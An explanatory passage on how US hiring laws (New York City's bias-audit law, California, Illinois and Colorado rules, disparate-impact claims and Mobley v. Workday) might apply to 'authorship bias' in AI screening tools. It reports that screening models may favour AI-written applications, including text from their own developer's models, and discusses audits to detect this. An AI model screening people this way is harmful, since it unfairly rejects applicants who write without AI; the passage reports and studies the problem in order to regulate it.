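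New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool could pass even if it favoured AI-written applications within every group.

State rules have a similar focus. California's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, even unintentionally. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 and later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Legislators may have changed it again since, so employers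 there should check the current version.

Authorship bias could still break these laws if it harmed a protected group. Suppose older applicants use chatbots less often, and a screening model therefore rejects more of them. They could argue that the model has a *disparate impact* on their group. The employer would have to defend its use of the model, and might struggle to explain why AI-style prose matters for the job. But the difference between groups may be too small to prove. An April 2025 presidential order also told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although individuals can still sue.

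*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, could show whether software suppliers are also responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the judge let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the claims concern race, age and disability, not whether a person or an AI wrote the applications.

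Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require employers to disclose whether they screen with AI and what safeguards they use, and that outside auditors could test for self-preference. To protect applicants who write without AI, those tests would also need to cover text by other developers' models. Even without a new law, an employer can make a paired audit a condition of its contract with the supplier, and require another before the supplier changes the model.
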